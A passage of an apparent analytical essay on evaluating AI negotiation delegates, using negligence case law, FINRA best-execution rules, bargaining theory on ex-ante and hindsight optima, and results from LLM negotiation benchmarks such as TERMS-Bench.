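Liang and Xu cite Imas and colleagues' finding that results vary across principals, but treat this variation as a separate question from whether agents advance their principals' economic interests. Separating the two questions makes sense for a company that writes one set of instructions for thousands of supplier contracts. They are hard to separate for a consumer product, because the service each customer gets depends on her own instructions.

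Vaccaro, whose negotiation experiments Colliander describes, hopes that powerful models will give bargaining skill to people who could never afford a representative. That depends partly on how well the delegate serves people who instruct it poorly. An evaluator should collect instructions from many real customers, including some who write only "get me a good deal", and report the spread of results as well as the average. If one delegate wins every Camry buyer $2,000 of surplus, and another wins $3,000 for half of them and $1,000 for the rest, their averages are the same, but a buyer who gives vague instructions should probably choose the first.

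## Using professional negligence law as a minimum standard

A client who regrets a deal her lawyer negotiated can sue him for professional negligence. Much like an evaluator, the court examines what the lawyer did and asks whether a competent lawyer would have left the client better off. It doesn't ask whether she got the best possible deal, so negligence law gives an evaluator a minimum standard rather than a target.

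The client generally has to prove that the lawyer owed her a duty of care, that he breached it by doing something a reasonably competent lawyer would not have done or failing to do something such a lawyer would have done, that the breach left her worse off, and that the court can express her loss in money.

### Bad advice in a divorce

In *Ziegelheim v. Apollo* (1992), Justice Handler of the New Jersey Supreme Court had to decide whether Miriam Ziegelheim could sue her lawyer, Stephen Apollo, over her divorce settlement. She had told Apollo that she suspected her husband of hiding $500,000 and asked him to investigate thoroughly. Apollo's accountant valued the couple's property at about $2,413,000. She accepted about $324,000 of it, plus alimony averaging $22,000 a year for fifteen years, which was less than half the yearly amount she had wanted.

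She said she had agreed only because Apollo told her that wives could expect no more than 10 to 20% of the property at trial. Her expert said that women in her position often received 50% or more. She also claimed that Apollo's poor investigation had missed about $149,000 of property. (Apollo denied giving the advice. The court assumed that her account was true only to decide whether she should have a trial.)

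If she was right on both points, she lost far more from the advice than from the investigation. Half of the $2,413,000 would have been about $880,000 more than she got, while half of the missing $149,000 is about $75,000.

On the day of the settlement, she told a judge that she understood the terms and thought them fair. The trial court in the malpractice case treated this as a reason to dismiss her claim. Handler disagreed, because clients rely heavily on their lawyers when deciding whether to accept an offer, so a badly advised client may sincerely call a bad offer fair. Another court had found the settlement fair, but Handler answered that a competent lawyer might still have obtained a better one.

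The standard he applied is the skill and knowledge that members of the profession in good standing normally have. For a lawyer negotiating a settlement, this includes investigating the facts, keeping the client informed, and knowing how often such cases succeed and what range of awards to expect. A delegate selling the machine would similarly need to find out what similar machines sell for before telling the owner that an offer is good.

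### Reasonable judgments that turn out badly

A lawyer who makes a sensible choice and is unlucky has not been negligent. American lawyers often call this protection judgmental immunity, although a court still has to decide whether the choice was sensible. Handler wrote that lawyers are not liable when reasonable strategies fail or when clients lose out by following reasonable advice. He added that the law "does not demand that they always secure optimum outcomes for their clients".

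The trial judge had offered Apollo much broader protection, reasoning that different lawyers give different opinions. That would have covered Apollo even if no competent lawyer would have predicted 10 to 20%. Handler's version covers only reasonable advice.

An evaluator can make the same distinction. In the earlier case, the delegate could name only one price, asked $8,000 and lost a buyer whose limit was $7,500. A human broker who knew no more than the delegate did would not have been negligent in asking that price. But if the owner had forwarded an email in which the buyer gave his budget as $7,500, and the delegate had never read it, asking $8,000 would have been careless. The result is the same in both cases, so the evaluator can't use it to tell them apart. She should have reviewers judge the choice before they learn that the buyer left, since people who know about a bad outcome tend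 to think it was predictable.

Some failures involve no judgment. Ziegelheim said that the written settlement left out tax protection that both sides had agreed to. Lawyers generally aren't liable for failing to persuade the other side, but Handler allowed this claim to proceed because Apollo allegedly had only to put agreed terms in writing. A delegate has just as little excuse for leaving the buyer's agreement to pay for transport out of the contract.

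### Clients who agreed to the deal

A year before *Ziegelheim*, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court had taken the opposite approach in *Muhammad v. Strassburger* (1991). A couple sued several doctors after their newborn son died following a failed circumcision, and settled for $26,500. They then sued their lawyers for failing to investigate the case fully and to sue everyone who might be responsible. The court barred the suit, holding that a client who has agreed to a settlement can't sue her lawyer over it unless he used fraud to get her agreement. The court feared that lawyers would otherwise hesitate to settle, and that second lawsuits would delay cases that had not yet been heard.

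In *Khalil v. Williams*, Justice Wecht (2022) called for the court to overrule *Muhammad*. He pointed out that clients, not lawyers, decide whether to settle, and that about 30,000 civil cases in Pennsylvania settled in 2020, while fewer than 1,000 went to trial. Every court elsewhere that had considered the rule had rejected it, and the chaos Pennsylvania's judges predicted had not followed. Two years before *Muhammad*, the same court had said that lawyers must use ordinary skill in settlement negotiations. *Muhammad* left that duty in place but took away most clients' means of enforcing it. In one early case, a man who had lost $250,000 because of his divorce lawyer's bad advice couldn't sue.

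Justice Mundy agreed with Wecht that the court should disapprove the rule. The majority, led by Justice Todd, left the question for another case, because the rule didn't apply to Ahlam Khalil's main complaint. She had accepted $17,500 from an insurer for water damage to her apartment, allegedly after her lawyers assured her that the settlement wouldn't affect her claims against the building's condominium association. She lost those claims because of the settlement. Todd explained that *Muhammad* stops clients from challenging the amount of a settlement, but not from suing over wrong advice about its legal effects.

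A Pennsylvania lawyer can be liable for carelessly telling a client that a settlement won't affect her other case, but not for carelessly telling her that a claim is worth only $26,500. One argument for the distinction is that nobody can know what a jury would have awarded if the case had gone to trial. An evaluator has less reason to draw this distinction, because whether the price was too low is one of the main things she wants to find out, and in a test she can rerun the negotiation with better advice. She also doesn't have to worry about adding cases to crowded courts.

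Even in New Jersey, agreeing to a settlement can count against a client who later sues their lawyer. In 2010 the state's Supreme Court held that clients who settled on negligent advice can sue their lawyers without first trying to undo the settlement. But in a later ruling that doesn't bind other courts, the state's Appellate Division rejected an injured man's claim that his lawyers' negligence had made him settle for too little. The court rejected it because he had settled voluntarily.

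### A better deal or no deal

A client can't win a negligence claim by proving careless work if the result would have been the same anyway. Michael Viner and Deborah Raffin Viner had founded an audiobook company, and in 1997 they sold much of their stock and gave up their jobs there. Their lawyer led them to believe that the agreement contained protections it didn't, such as the freedom to compete with the company if it stopped paying them. A jury found the lawyer and his firm liable on seven claims and awarded the couple $13.3 million.

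An appeal court reduced this to $8.1 million but let the Viners win even though they hadn't tried to prove that the buyer would have accepted better terms. It reasoned that a negotiation could have ended in so many ways that a jury would face an almost endless list of "what-ifs". In *Viner v. Sweet* (2003), the Supreme Court of California reversed that judgment. It held that a client must show that she would more likely than not have done better without the negligence. She can do this by proving either that she would have got a better deal or that she would have made no deal and been better off.

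Suppose a delegate sells the machine for $8,000 but carelessly agrees to a one-year guarantee. Repairs cost the owner $2,500, so she keeps $5,500. Her loss depends on what would have happened if the delegate had done its job properly.

| With competent work | She would have kept | Her loss |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer pays $8,000 without a guarantee | $8,000 | $2,500 |
| The buyer pays $7,200 without a guarantee | $7,200 | $1,700 |
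| She turns him down and sells to the dealer | $6,000 | $500 |
| He insists on the guarantee and she accepts it | $5,500 | $0 |

The first two rows are better deals. In the third, there is no deal, and she gets her reservation value. In the fourth, the delegate was careless, but this did not change the outcome.

The Viners objected that the other side, by then their opponent in other disputes, was unlikely to testify that it would have given them more. The court replied that circumstantial evidence is enough. For instance, the owner of the machine could show that the buyer had recently bought two similar machines without guarantees. In response to the concern about endless hypotheticals, the court observed that every causal claim requires a comparison with something that didn't happen.

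### Paying for a lost chance

Suppose a lawyer settles a claim too early, and competent advice would have given the client a 40% chance of another $100,000. If the client has to prove on the balance of probabilities that she would have got the money, she gets nothing, because the chance was below 50%. If the court instead compensates her for losing the chance, she gets $40,000. The table also shows the results for a 60% chance.

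| Chance of another $100,000 | Award on the balance of probabilities | Award for loss of the chance |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | $0 | $40,000 |
| 60% | $100,000 | $60,000 |

If a lawyer's carelessness deprives 100 clients of a 40% chance each of receiving $100,000, the group loses about $4 million. Requiring proof on the balance of probabilities leaves them with nothing, while compensating them for the lost chance gives them $4 million. If each client loses a 60% chance, the group loses about $6 million, but receives $10 million under the first rule and $6 million under the second. Compensation for the chance therefore matches the group's total loss but no individual client's loss. In the 40% case, the 40 clients who would have received $100,000 get $60,000 too little, and the other 60 get $40,000 they would not otherwise have had.

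An evaluator should score the lost chance because she wants to know what a delegate's mistakes cost on average. Her estimates will be rough, and scoring the lost chance also limits the effect of small changes in them. If she revises a chance from 49% to 51%, the award on the balance of probabilities rises from nothing to $100,000, while the award for the lost chance rises by only $2,000.

English courts award damages for a lost chance when the result depended on what someone else would have done. The leading case concerns a retailer that bought 48 shops from the Gillow Group for £26 million. To obtain four of them, it had to buy a company that might still be liable for leases it had passed on to other tenants. The retailer's solicitors drafted a promise from Gillow that no such liabilities existed. Gillow's solicitors deleted the promise, and the retailer's solicitors failed to warn their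 client of the risk. Some of the later tenants defaulted, which cost the retailer a great deal of money.

In *Allied Maples Group Ltd v Simmons & Simmons*, Lord Justice Stuart Smith (1995) held that the retailer had to prove on the balance of probabilities that, with proper advice, it would have gone back to Gillow and asked for protection. The retailer then had to show only a real or substantial chance that Gillow would have agreed, and the size of that chance would determine the damages.

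To decide whether the chance was substantial, he looked at each side's bargaining position. The retailer badly wanted the shops and probably wouldn't have abandoned the deal, so Gillow could have refused without losing the sale. But both sides had intended the retailer to get the company free of old liabilities, and Gillow probably thought the risk was small. An evaluator can look for the same kinds of evidence in a transcript when she can't rerun the negotiation.

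The UK Supreme Court confirmed this approach, including for negotiated deals, in *Perry v Raleys Solicitors* (2019). A retired miner with a hand condition had settled his compensation claim for £11,600. His solicitors had failed to advise him properly about a further payment, worth about £17,300 to him, for miners who needed help with jobs such as gardening and decorating. But the trial judge found that his condition hadn't significantly limited his ability to do those jobs, so he couldn't honestly have claimed the payment. The Supreme Court agreed that the solicitors owed him nothing, because courts shouldn't compensate people for losing the chance to make a dishonest claim. For the same reason, an evaluator shouldn't count a delegate's failure to invent a rival bidder as a loss, even if the lie would have worked.

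English courts still treat the client's own choices as all or nothing, which can produce odd results. Suppose there is a 60% chance that she would have followed good advice, and a 40% chance that the other side would then have paid another $100,000. Her average loss is $24,000, but a court would award $40,000 because it treats her following the advice as certain once it is more likely than not. If the chance that she would have followed the advice is 45%, her average loss is $18,000 and the award is zero.

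The law firm HFW explains that claimants may find it hard to prove what a third party would have done. They can at least testify about what they themselves would have done. An evaluator can get better evidence by asking the owner, before she learns how the negotiation ended, what she would have done. If the delegate had authority to accept offers by itself, the evaluator may not need to ask.

A court also needs a minimum chance to keep out speculative claims. Evans (2025), in *Allied Maples v Simmons & Simmons thirty years on*, argues that the English rule works well in practice, but that recent law is wrong to set the minimum for a substantial chance at 10%. Under that cut-off, a claimant who lost a 9% chance of $100,000 recovers nothing, while one who lost an 11% chance recovers $11,000. An evaluator needs no minimum if she has enough data to estimate small chances. A mistake that loses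 the owner a 5% chance of another $1,000 costs only $50 on average, but it's worth fixing in a delegate that sells 10,000 machines.

### Duties of agents and stockbrokers

Most people who negotiate for others are not lawyers, but section 8.08 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's summary of American agency law, covers agents in general. Unless the principal and agent agree otherwise, an agent must use the care, competence and diligence that agents normally use in similar circumstances. An agent who claims special skills must meet the standard of agents who have them. A broker who advertises herself as an expert in industrial equipment must therefore meet a higher standard than a neighbour who sells a machine for its owner as a favour.

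This gives an evaluator a reason to read a delegate's advertising. If one company promises an expert negotiator and another promises help with drafting offers, she can expect more from the first. The Restatement treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it, so the legal duty would fall on a person or company rather than on the delegate. The word "normally" also ties the standard to current practice, which may improve if machines become better negotiators than people.

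Stockbrokers must be diligent in seeking the best price for a customer, but they don't have to guarantee it. FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms, sets out this duty in *5310. Best Execution and Interpositioning*. A firm must use reasonable diligence to find the best market for a security, so that the customer's price is as favourable as possible under prevailing market conditions. Whether the firm was diligent depends on factors including the state of the market, the size and type of the transaction, and how many markets it checked.

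Suppose a broker sells 1,000 shares at $50.00 while another exchange is paying $50.02, costing the customer $20. The broker may still have met the best-execution rule if he compared the exchanges and the price moved while the order was on its way, but he probably hasn't if he never looks beyond one exchange because it pays him for orders. Mondaq's *FINRA Cautions Firms on Best Execution and Payment for Order Flow Compliance* reports FINRA's warning that firms may not let such payments interfere with best execution.

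The number of markets checked is a useful measure of a delegate too. A delegate that bargains brilliantly with the first buyer to reply may get a lower price than a mediocre bargainer that contacts ten. However, while a regulator can compare a share price with the prices available elsewhere at the same moment, no public quotation shows the most that one buyer would pay for a used machine. Best execution is therefore more helpful for judging how a delegate searches than how it bargains.

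According to FINRA's *Customer Order Handling*, firms that don't review every order must conduct "regular and rigorous" reviews of the prices their customers get. A company whose delegate negotiates thousands of small supply contracts could likewise regularly compare the prices it gets with those of other suppliers.

The details of best execution may change. Quadrant Regulatory's *FINRA Regulatory Notice 26-15 Best Execution Guidance* describes FINRA's current review of its guidance, which was open for comments until September 25, 2026. FINRA is reviewing the guidance partly because the US Securities and Exchange Commission has proposed repealing a separate rule that generally prevents trades at prices worse than the protected quotations on other markets. FINRA says the duty of reasonable diligence would apply with or without that rule.

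### A review form for one transcript

An evaluator can combine these standards in a short form. Suppose a buyer offers $7,500 for the machine and says that he may be able to pay more after talking to his business partner on Monday. The delegate tells the owner that machines like hers never fetch more than $7,500. It hasn't looked up any sales, and similar machines have recently sold for $8,500. She accepts. The completed form might look like this:

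| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
| What did the delegate undertake to do? | Find a buyer, negotiate the price and advise the owner on offers |
| Did it gather the facts that a competent representative would have gathered? | No, it looked up no recent sales |
| How many possible buyers did it contact? | Six, which is reasonable for this kind of machine |
| Did it pass on every offer? | Yes |
| Could a competent representative have given the same advice? | No, recent sales contradicted it |
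| Does the contract match what the parties agreed? | Yes |
| Would the owner have acted differently with good advice? | Yes, she would have waited until Monday |
| Would the buyer have agreed to more? | In 40 of 100 reruns he paid $8,500, and in the rest he paid $7,500 |
| What did the mistake cost her? | $400 on average |

In each rerun, the evaluator goes back to the point just before the bad advice, replaces it with competent advice, and lets the negotiation continue. Even after a hundred reruns, the true chance could easily be anywhere from 30% to 50%, so the loss is roughly $300 to $500. Under the balance-of-probabilities standard, the owner would get nothing.

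The hardest question is whether a competent representative could have given the same advice. Courts usually rely on experts to answer it, and each side in *Ziegelheim* had its own. The evaluator could show several brokers the transcript up to the point where the delegate gave its advice, without telling them how the negotiation ended. If they disagree about whether the owner should wait for Monday, either recommendation is probably reasonable. If they all say that the delegate should have looked up recent sales first, the delegate was careless.

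The form should record careless work even when it did no harm. If the buyer had never been willing to pay more than $7,500, the owner would have no case in court. But a delegate that makes up market prices will probably do it again, and the next owner may lose $1,000.

### Mediocre work and small losses

A delegate can pass this review in every sale and still be a poor choice. Of the ten brokers in the earlier example, Irwin averaged $7,400 and the group averaged $8,060. Yet each of Irwin's decisions may have been one that a competent broker would make. Conceding $100 a little early and accepting an offer on Thursday rather than waiting for Friday are both matters of judgment. A delegate that makes all these choices slightly too cautiously could earn the owner $660 less than an average broker would, without making a mistake that a reviewer could call negligent. An evaluator can see the pattern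 only by comparing average prices over many sales.

Court cases are also a poor guide to how often representatives do careless work, because most losses are too small to sue over. The owner's $400 would pay for 80 minutes of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour. If a delegate carelessly sold the folding bike for $38 instead of $65, the bike's owner would probably not sue over $27. If the same mistake happened in 100,000 sales, customers would lose $2.7 million, but the company running the delegate might never be sued.

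## Calculating the best result before and after the fact

A negligence review sets a minimum standard. For a simple sale, an evaluator can also calculate the best achievable result, using either only the information the delegate had (the ex-ante optimum) or that information plus the buyer's secret limit (the hindsight optimum).

Write u(s, v) for the principal's surplus when her delegate follows strategy s and the counterpart's private information is v, and let E stand for the average over everything v might be. Over many negotiations,

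ex-ante optimum = max over s of E[u(s, v)]

hindsight optimum = E[max over s of u(s, v)].

The ex-ante optimum uses one strategy for every buyer because the delegate can't tell them apart. To calculate the hindsight optimum, the evaluator picks the best strategy for each buyer and averages the results. The hindsight optimum is therefore never lower than the ex-ante optimum, and it is often much higher.

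### One price for the machine

Suppose the delegate in the machine sale may name one price, p. A buyer whose limit is equally likely to be anything from $6,000 to $10,000 takes it with a probability of (10,000 − p)/4,000. The principal then gets p − 6,000 more than the dealer would pay, so her expected surplus is

(p − 6,000)(10,000 − p)/4,000.

The two brackets always add up to 4,000, so their product is largest when they are equal. The best single price is therefore $8,000, which earns her an average surplus of $1,000. More buyers accept at $7,000, and each sale brings in more at $9,000, but either price earns her only $750 on average.

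With hindsight, the delegate could charge each buyer exactly his limit. The average limit is $8,000, so the hindsight optimum is $2,000. A faultless delegate therefore scores 50% against it.

Better information can raise the ex-ante optimum. Suppose the delegate can find out whether the buyer's limit is above or below $8,000. If the limit is above $8,000, the best price is still $8,000, and every such buyer pays it, for a surplus of $2,000. If the limit is below $8,000, the best price is $7,000, which half of those buyers accept, for an average surplus of $500. The two cases are equally likely, so the ex-ante optimum rises to $1,250.

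The hint is therefore worth up to $250 a sale. All the gain comes from buyers with limits below $8,000, some of whom now buy instead of leaving. A delegate should pay $100 for a report on the buyer's finances that reveals the hint, but not $300. If the delegate could have gotten the hint for free by asking the buyer about his budget, the evaluator should use $1,250 as the optimum. A delegate that never asks and averages $1,000 then scores 80%, even though it set the best price given what it knew.

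### How the rules of the sale change the optimum

Now suppose the delegate may name a second, lower price if the buyer refuses the first, and that buyers accept the first price they can afford. The evaluator can solve this by working backwards from the second price. A buyer who has refused the first price has a limit somewhere between $6,000 and that price, so the best second price is halfway between them. The best first price is then $8,667, followed by $7,333, and the average surplus rises to $1,333.

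The parties could also agree to split the surplus evenly if someone they both trust checked their limits. The table compares these rules with one in which the buyer knows about the dealer's offer and names the only price.

| Rule | Machines the buyer gets | Seller's average surplus | Buyer's average surplus | Average surplus lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller names one price | 50% | $1,000 | $500 | $500 |
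| Seller may name two prices | 67% | $1,333 | $444 | $222 |
| Even split with verified limits | 100% | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| Buyer names one price | 100% | $0 | $2,000 | $0 |

The seller averages $1,000 both with a single price and with an even split, but the even split produces a deal every time. The even split would not work without the verification, because a buyer with a limit of $9,600 could claim a limit of $7,000 and pay $6,500 instead of $7,800.

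An average of $1,000 is the best possible result if the seller may name only one price, but only 75% of the optimum if she may name two. The optimum depends just as much on the assumption about buyers. Riley and Zeckhauser (1983) showed in *Optimal Selling Strategies* that haggling earns a seller no more than a firm price if the buyer foresees the whole procedure. Such a buyer would wait for the $7,333 price, and the optimum would fall back to $1,000.

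### Deals that private information prevents

When the seller names one price, half the sales fail even though every buyer would have paid more than the dealer would. Letting the buyer name the price avoids this, but only because the buyer knows the seller will take $6,000. If both sides have secret limits, no rule can ensure that every worthwhile deal goes through.

In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved that no procedure can guarantee a deal whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does, unless an outsider subsidises it. They assumed that the buyer's and seller's limits are independent, that their possible ranges overlap, and that either party may walk away. The subsidy is needed because a buyer will admit to a high limit, and a seller to a low one, only if the admission doesn't worsen the price. One way to ensure this is to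 give each of them a gain equal to the entire surplus, but the deal produces only half of that total, so an outsider would have to supply the rest.

*Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) shows how deals can fail when both sides write down a price and trade at the midpoint only if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. Suppose the seller's limit is now also secret and equally likely to be anything from $6,000 to $10,000. In the equilibrium that Chatterjee and Samuelson found, a seller who needs $7,500 asks for $8,000, and a buyer who would pay $8,200 bids $7,800. They don't trade, although a deal would have created $700 of surplus. Each was still right not to name their true limit, because asking for more or bidding less earns more on average.

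In this equilibrium the parties trade only if their limits are at least $1,000 apart. They complete 56% of the worthwhile deals but capture 84% of the possible surplus, because the deals they lose are the least valuable ones. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other rule achieves a higher average surplus when limits are spread evenly like this.

Two delegates who lose 44% of worthwhile deals could therefore be playing as well as possible. An evaluator can check by sorting the failed deals by how much value they would have created. If the delegates also lose deals that would have created $3,000, private information does not excuse those losses under this rule.

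### Regret and competitive ratios

Regret is the gap between what a delegate earned and what the best alternative strategy would have earned, so it depends on which alternatives the evaluator allows. A delegate that always asks $7,500 for the machine averages $937.50. The best single price would have averaged $62.50 more, and charging every buyer his limit would have averaged $1,062.50 more. A developer can eliminate the $62.50 gap by changing the price, but earning the other $1,000 would require knowing each buyer's limit, which the delegate doesn't.

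A competitive ratio is the share of the hindsight optimum that a strategy reaches in the worst case. For the $8,000 price it is zero, because a buyer with a limit of $7,999 would reject it. Researchers who study trade between one buyer and one seller usually take the worst case over probability distributions rather than over individual buyers. *Improved Approximation to First-Best Gains-from-Trade* (Fei, 2022) analyses a rule in which a coin toss decides who makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. If each side knows how likely the other's possible limits are, the rule captures on average at least 1/3.15, or about 32%, of the total surplus available with full information. When both limits are spread evenly between $6,000 and $10,000, it captures 75%. A delegate pair that captures 40% in that case has done badly despite exceeding the guarantee, because the coin-toss rule would have captured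 nearly twice as much.

Averaging percentages can also favor a less profitable price. For the $8,000 price, dividing the average surplus by the average zone of possible agreement gives $1,000/$2,000, or 50%. Zhang and colleagues instead calculate the share won in each negotiation and average the shares. The same price then scores only 35%, and a delegate could raise its score to 37% by asking $7,472, although the principal's average surplus would fall from $1,000 to $930. The average of shares gives a negotiation with $500 at stake the same weight as one with $4,000, so it rewards a delegate for closing more small deals even if it earns less on large ones.

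### Judging a decision by how it turned out

Experiments have measured how much knowing a result distorts people's view of what was foreseeable. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), Fischhoff had people read about a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who weren't told the outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. Asking people to answer as if they didn't know the outcome did not remove the effect.

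Kamin and Rachlinski found something similar in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), where people judged whether a city should take extra precautions against a flood. Three quarters of those who judged beforehand thought a flood too unlikely to justify the precautions. Most of those who learned that the flood had happened thought the city was negligent not to take them.

Telling evaluators the odds doesn't solve the problem either. In Baron and Hershey's *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), people gave a surgeon's decision to operate a lower rating if the patient had died, even though they knew the odds the surgeon had faced.

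This doesn't affect the formula for the ex-ante optimum, because the formula doesn't include the actual buyer's limit. But the evaluator still has to choose the range of possible limits. If she already knows that the buyer would have paid $9,600, a range of $8,000 to $10,000 may seem obvious to her, so she should fix the range before she learns the result.

### When a rejected settlement counts as an error

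The hindsight comparison is easy for real negotiations over lawsuits, because a court eventually sets a figure. *Let's Not Make a Deal* (Kiser, Asher and McShane, 2008) examined 2,054 California cases that went to trial or arbitration after the two sides failed to settle. The study counted an error if a party's result was no better than the last proposal it had refused. Plaintiffs erred in 61.2% of cases, at an average cost of $43,100. Defendants erred in only 24.3%, but at an average cost of $1,140,000. Neither side erred in the remaining 14.5%.

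The study has become teaching material for lawyers, for example in the Contra Costa County Bar Association's *A Mediation Skills Workshop*. Kiser and colleagues call decision error "strictly a mathematical calculation" that doesn't imply negligence. Sensible decisions can produce high error rates, so the study doesn't show that most plaintiffs should have accepted the settlement offers.

Suppose a plaintiff has a 40% chance of winning $500,000 at trial, so a trial is worth $200,000 to her on average. The defendant offers $100,000 and she demands $300,000. Ignoring legal costs and risk aversion, each is right to refuse the other's proposal. Judged by the outcome, however, one of them always made an error. There is a 60% chance that she loses and would have been $100,000 better off accepting the offer, and a 40% chance that she wins and the defendant would have saved $200,000 by meeting her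 demand.

The averages suggest that something like this happened in California. Weighted by the number of cases, the study's figures imply that plaintiffs turned down a last offer of about $112,000 and won about $536,000. Defendants turned down a last demand of about $667,000. Before legal costs, then, each side as a group did better by going to trial than it would have by accepting the other's final proposal. Medical malpractice plaintiffs had the worst error rate, 80.8%, but their average award was about $235,000 and the average last offer was about $31,000. (A few enormous awards account for much of this, and a plaintiff with bills to pay may sensibly prefer a certain $31,000.)

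When Kiser and colleagues looked for the factors that best predicted error, their final models included none of the lawyers' characteristics, such as experience or the rank of their law school. The type of case, the kind of damages, the forum and the use of formal settlement offers with cost penalties were better predictors. This also suggests that the errors may not mostly reflect poor judgment, since one might expect better lawyers to make fewer of them. But poor judgment could still be the main cause, because experienced lawyers may share the same biases.

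The count also includes cases that hardly involve a decision. The researchers recorded a missing offer as $0, so a plaintiff who received no offer and lost at trial counts as having made an error, at no cost. They also couldn't include cases that settled, so a lawyer who always advises clients to accept the first offer would never appear in the data, however much money that advice cost them.

On the other hand, Fulcrum Inquiry (2009), a consultancy, points out that the figures leave out most of what the parties spent on lawyers and trials, so the errors cost more than they appear to. If the trial in the example cost each side $40,000, any settlement between $160,000 and $240,000 would have left both better off. The mistake was then that neither side proposed one, and a measure that counts only refused offers doesn't include it. Money may also not be the only aim. According to Trueman, some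 lawyers who made "bad" decisions by this measure would try the same cases again, because they define success differently.

An evaluator who counted errors this way would misjudge delegates too. A delegate that asks $8,000 for the machine earns the principal $1,000 on average, but loses half its buyers, all of whom would have paid more than the dealer. A delegate that asks $6,500 loses only an eighth of its buyers, but earns the principal just $437.50 on average.

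### Rational players in a supply chain

For longer negotiations, the evaluator has to specify how the other side will respond to each offer. Liang and Xu do this with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is the best reply to the other's at every stage, given what the player believes. Players revise their beliefs after each move by Bayes' rule, giving more weight to the possibilities that best explain the move.

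In the game, a seller makes goods for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells them for $60. The buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, while the seller thinks the two are equally likely. They have up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment, and delay makes any deal worth less. A player with a patience of 0.9, for instance, values a dollar in the next round at 90 cents.

A buyer with high demand would like to appear to have low demand, because the seller can't ask a small customer for as much. An impatient buyer with low demand may have to order fewer than 40 units to prove that its demand is low, since a high-demand buyer would lose too much in sales by ordering so few. In the equilibrium, a buyer who moves first makes an offer that reveals its demand, and the seller accepts. If the seller moves first, a high-demand buyer accepts immediately, while a low-demand buyer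 makes a counteroffer that the seller accepts. Rational players therefore need only 1.25 rounds on average.

Rational players keep 96.4% of the possible surplus after losses from delay, while the language models kept 66.2%, so private information explains only a small part of the models' shortfall. One reason for the shortfall is that the models playing the seller didn't use their opening offer to find out the buyer's demand. They proposed 60.5 units on average, close to the average of the two possible demands but not suited to either.

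Deducting the cost of delay also changes the ranking. Qwen3-Max and Gemini 2.5 Flash both captured 98.7% of the surplus before the deduction. After it, Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 79.3% and Qwen3-Max kept 50.8%, the lowest of the nine models. However, a round between two models takes seconds, and Liang and Xu treat the discounted figures as a stress test rather than an estimate of what a firm would lose.

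The equilibrium is less helpful for judging how well a delegate served one side. When the buyer's patience was 0.4 and the seller's 0.9, rational play would give the buyer about 13% of the surplus. The models playing the buyer got 40.2%, three times as much, because the models playing the seller conceded far more than a rational seller would. A better buyer might have taken 60% from the same sellers. With the patience reversed, the buyers got 70.9% instead of about 91%, and the equilibrium again doesn't measure how much these sellers would have given up.

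A principal's best achievable result comes from the best reply to the counterparts her delegate will actually meet. It matches the equilibrium result, where both sides play perfectly, only if those counterparts play their equilibrium strategies.

### Bayesian traders and truthful bidders

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* compares people and language models with a program written for the task. Three players each hold ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player has a private value between 10 cents and $1 for each of the other colours. The players take turns proposing a total of nine trades.

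In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, the researchers couldn't find a workable equilibrium for the game, so they calculated a hindsight ceiling, the largest total gain that someone who knew every value could arrange without leaving any player worse off. In the three-colour version, people reached 59% of this ceiling and GPT-4o reached 62%. Purpose-built programs, which the paper calls Bayesian agents, reached 74–80% across the versions of the game.

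A Bayesian agent multiplies its gain from each possible trade by the chance that another player will accept, and proposes the trade with the highest product. After each acceptance or refusal, it rules out any chip values that would have led to a different response. Suppose the agent values blue chips at 90 cents. If it offers one green chip for one blue, it gains 40 cents, and there is a 69% chance that at least one of the other two players values blue at less than 50 cents and accepts. If it asks for two blue chips, it gains $1.30, but the chance of acceptance falls to 31%. The second offer is worth 40 cents on average, compared with 28 cents for the first. This explains why the Bayesian agents did best even though other players often refused their proposals.

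The agents' score is not the ex-ante optimum. They look only one trade ahead, so better planning might beat them, and nobody knows how much of the remaining 20–26% is unattainable because of private information. They also assume that others accept any trade that benefits them. That assumption suits games against copies of themselves, which is how the study tested them, but it would be wrong for people who reject trades they find unfair. The language models dated from May 2024, so their 62% is weak evidence of how current ones would perform.

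In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, the ex-ante and hindsight optima coincide, because a bidder can never do better than to bid exactly what the item is worth to her, whatever the others bid. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran this type of auction 30 times with each of two language models. The item went to the bidder who valued it most every time. One model bid its true value in every trial, while the other did so in only 3.3% but usually bid close to it. The second model's small deviations did not change who won in these trials, but with a closer rival they could lose it the item or make it overpay.

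### The reference policy in TERMS-Bench

Zhang and colleagues come closest to calculating an ex-ante optimum for haggling. Their scripted counterpart has a secret limit, a degree of urgency, and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. The reference policy starts with probabilities for each combination and revises them after every response. The researchers find the policy's best move by working backwards from the last of ten rounds, as in the two-price sale of the machine.

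The reference has a slight advantage over a delegate because it uses the labels that determine the tone of the counterpart's messages, while a delegate has to infer the tone from the text. But it is calculated using only limits $50 apart and a handful of levels of urgency, so it is slightly imprecise and can miss the exact optimum.

Claude Opus 4.6 scores 69% of the zone and 76.3% of the reference, which implies that the reference policy wins roughly 90% of the zone. In the one-price machine sale, the ex-ante optimum is only 50% of the hindsight optimum. Most of the difference comes from the rules. TERMS-Bench's counterpart never walks out over an offer it could afford, so a delegate can hold out for ten rounds at little risk. If the seller of the machine could name ten prices to buyers who accept the first they can afford, she would average $1,818, or 91% of the hindsight optimum, though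 she would average less with real buyers who lose patience.

The researchers also tested why models fall short of the reference. They reran negotiations, first giving the model the correct probabilities for the counterpart's limit, urgency and stance, then giving it the true values. For GPT-4o-mini, 98% of the gap remained even with the true values, so more information about buyers would hardly improve its results.

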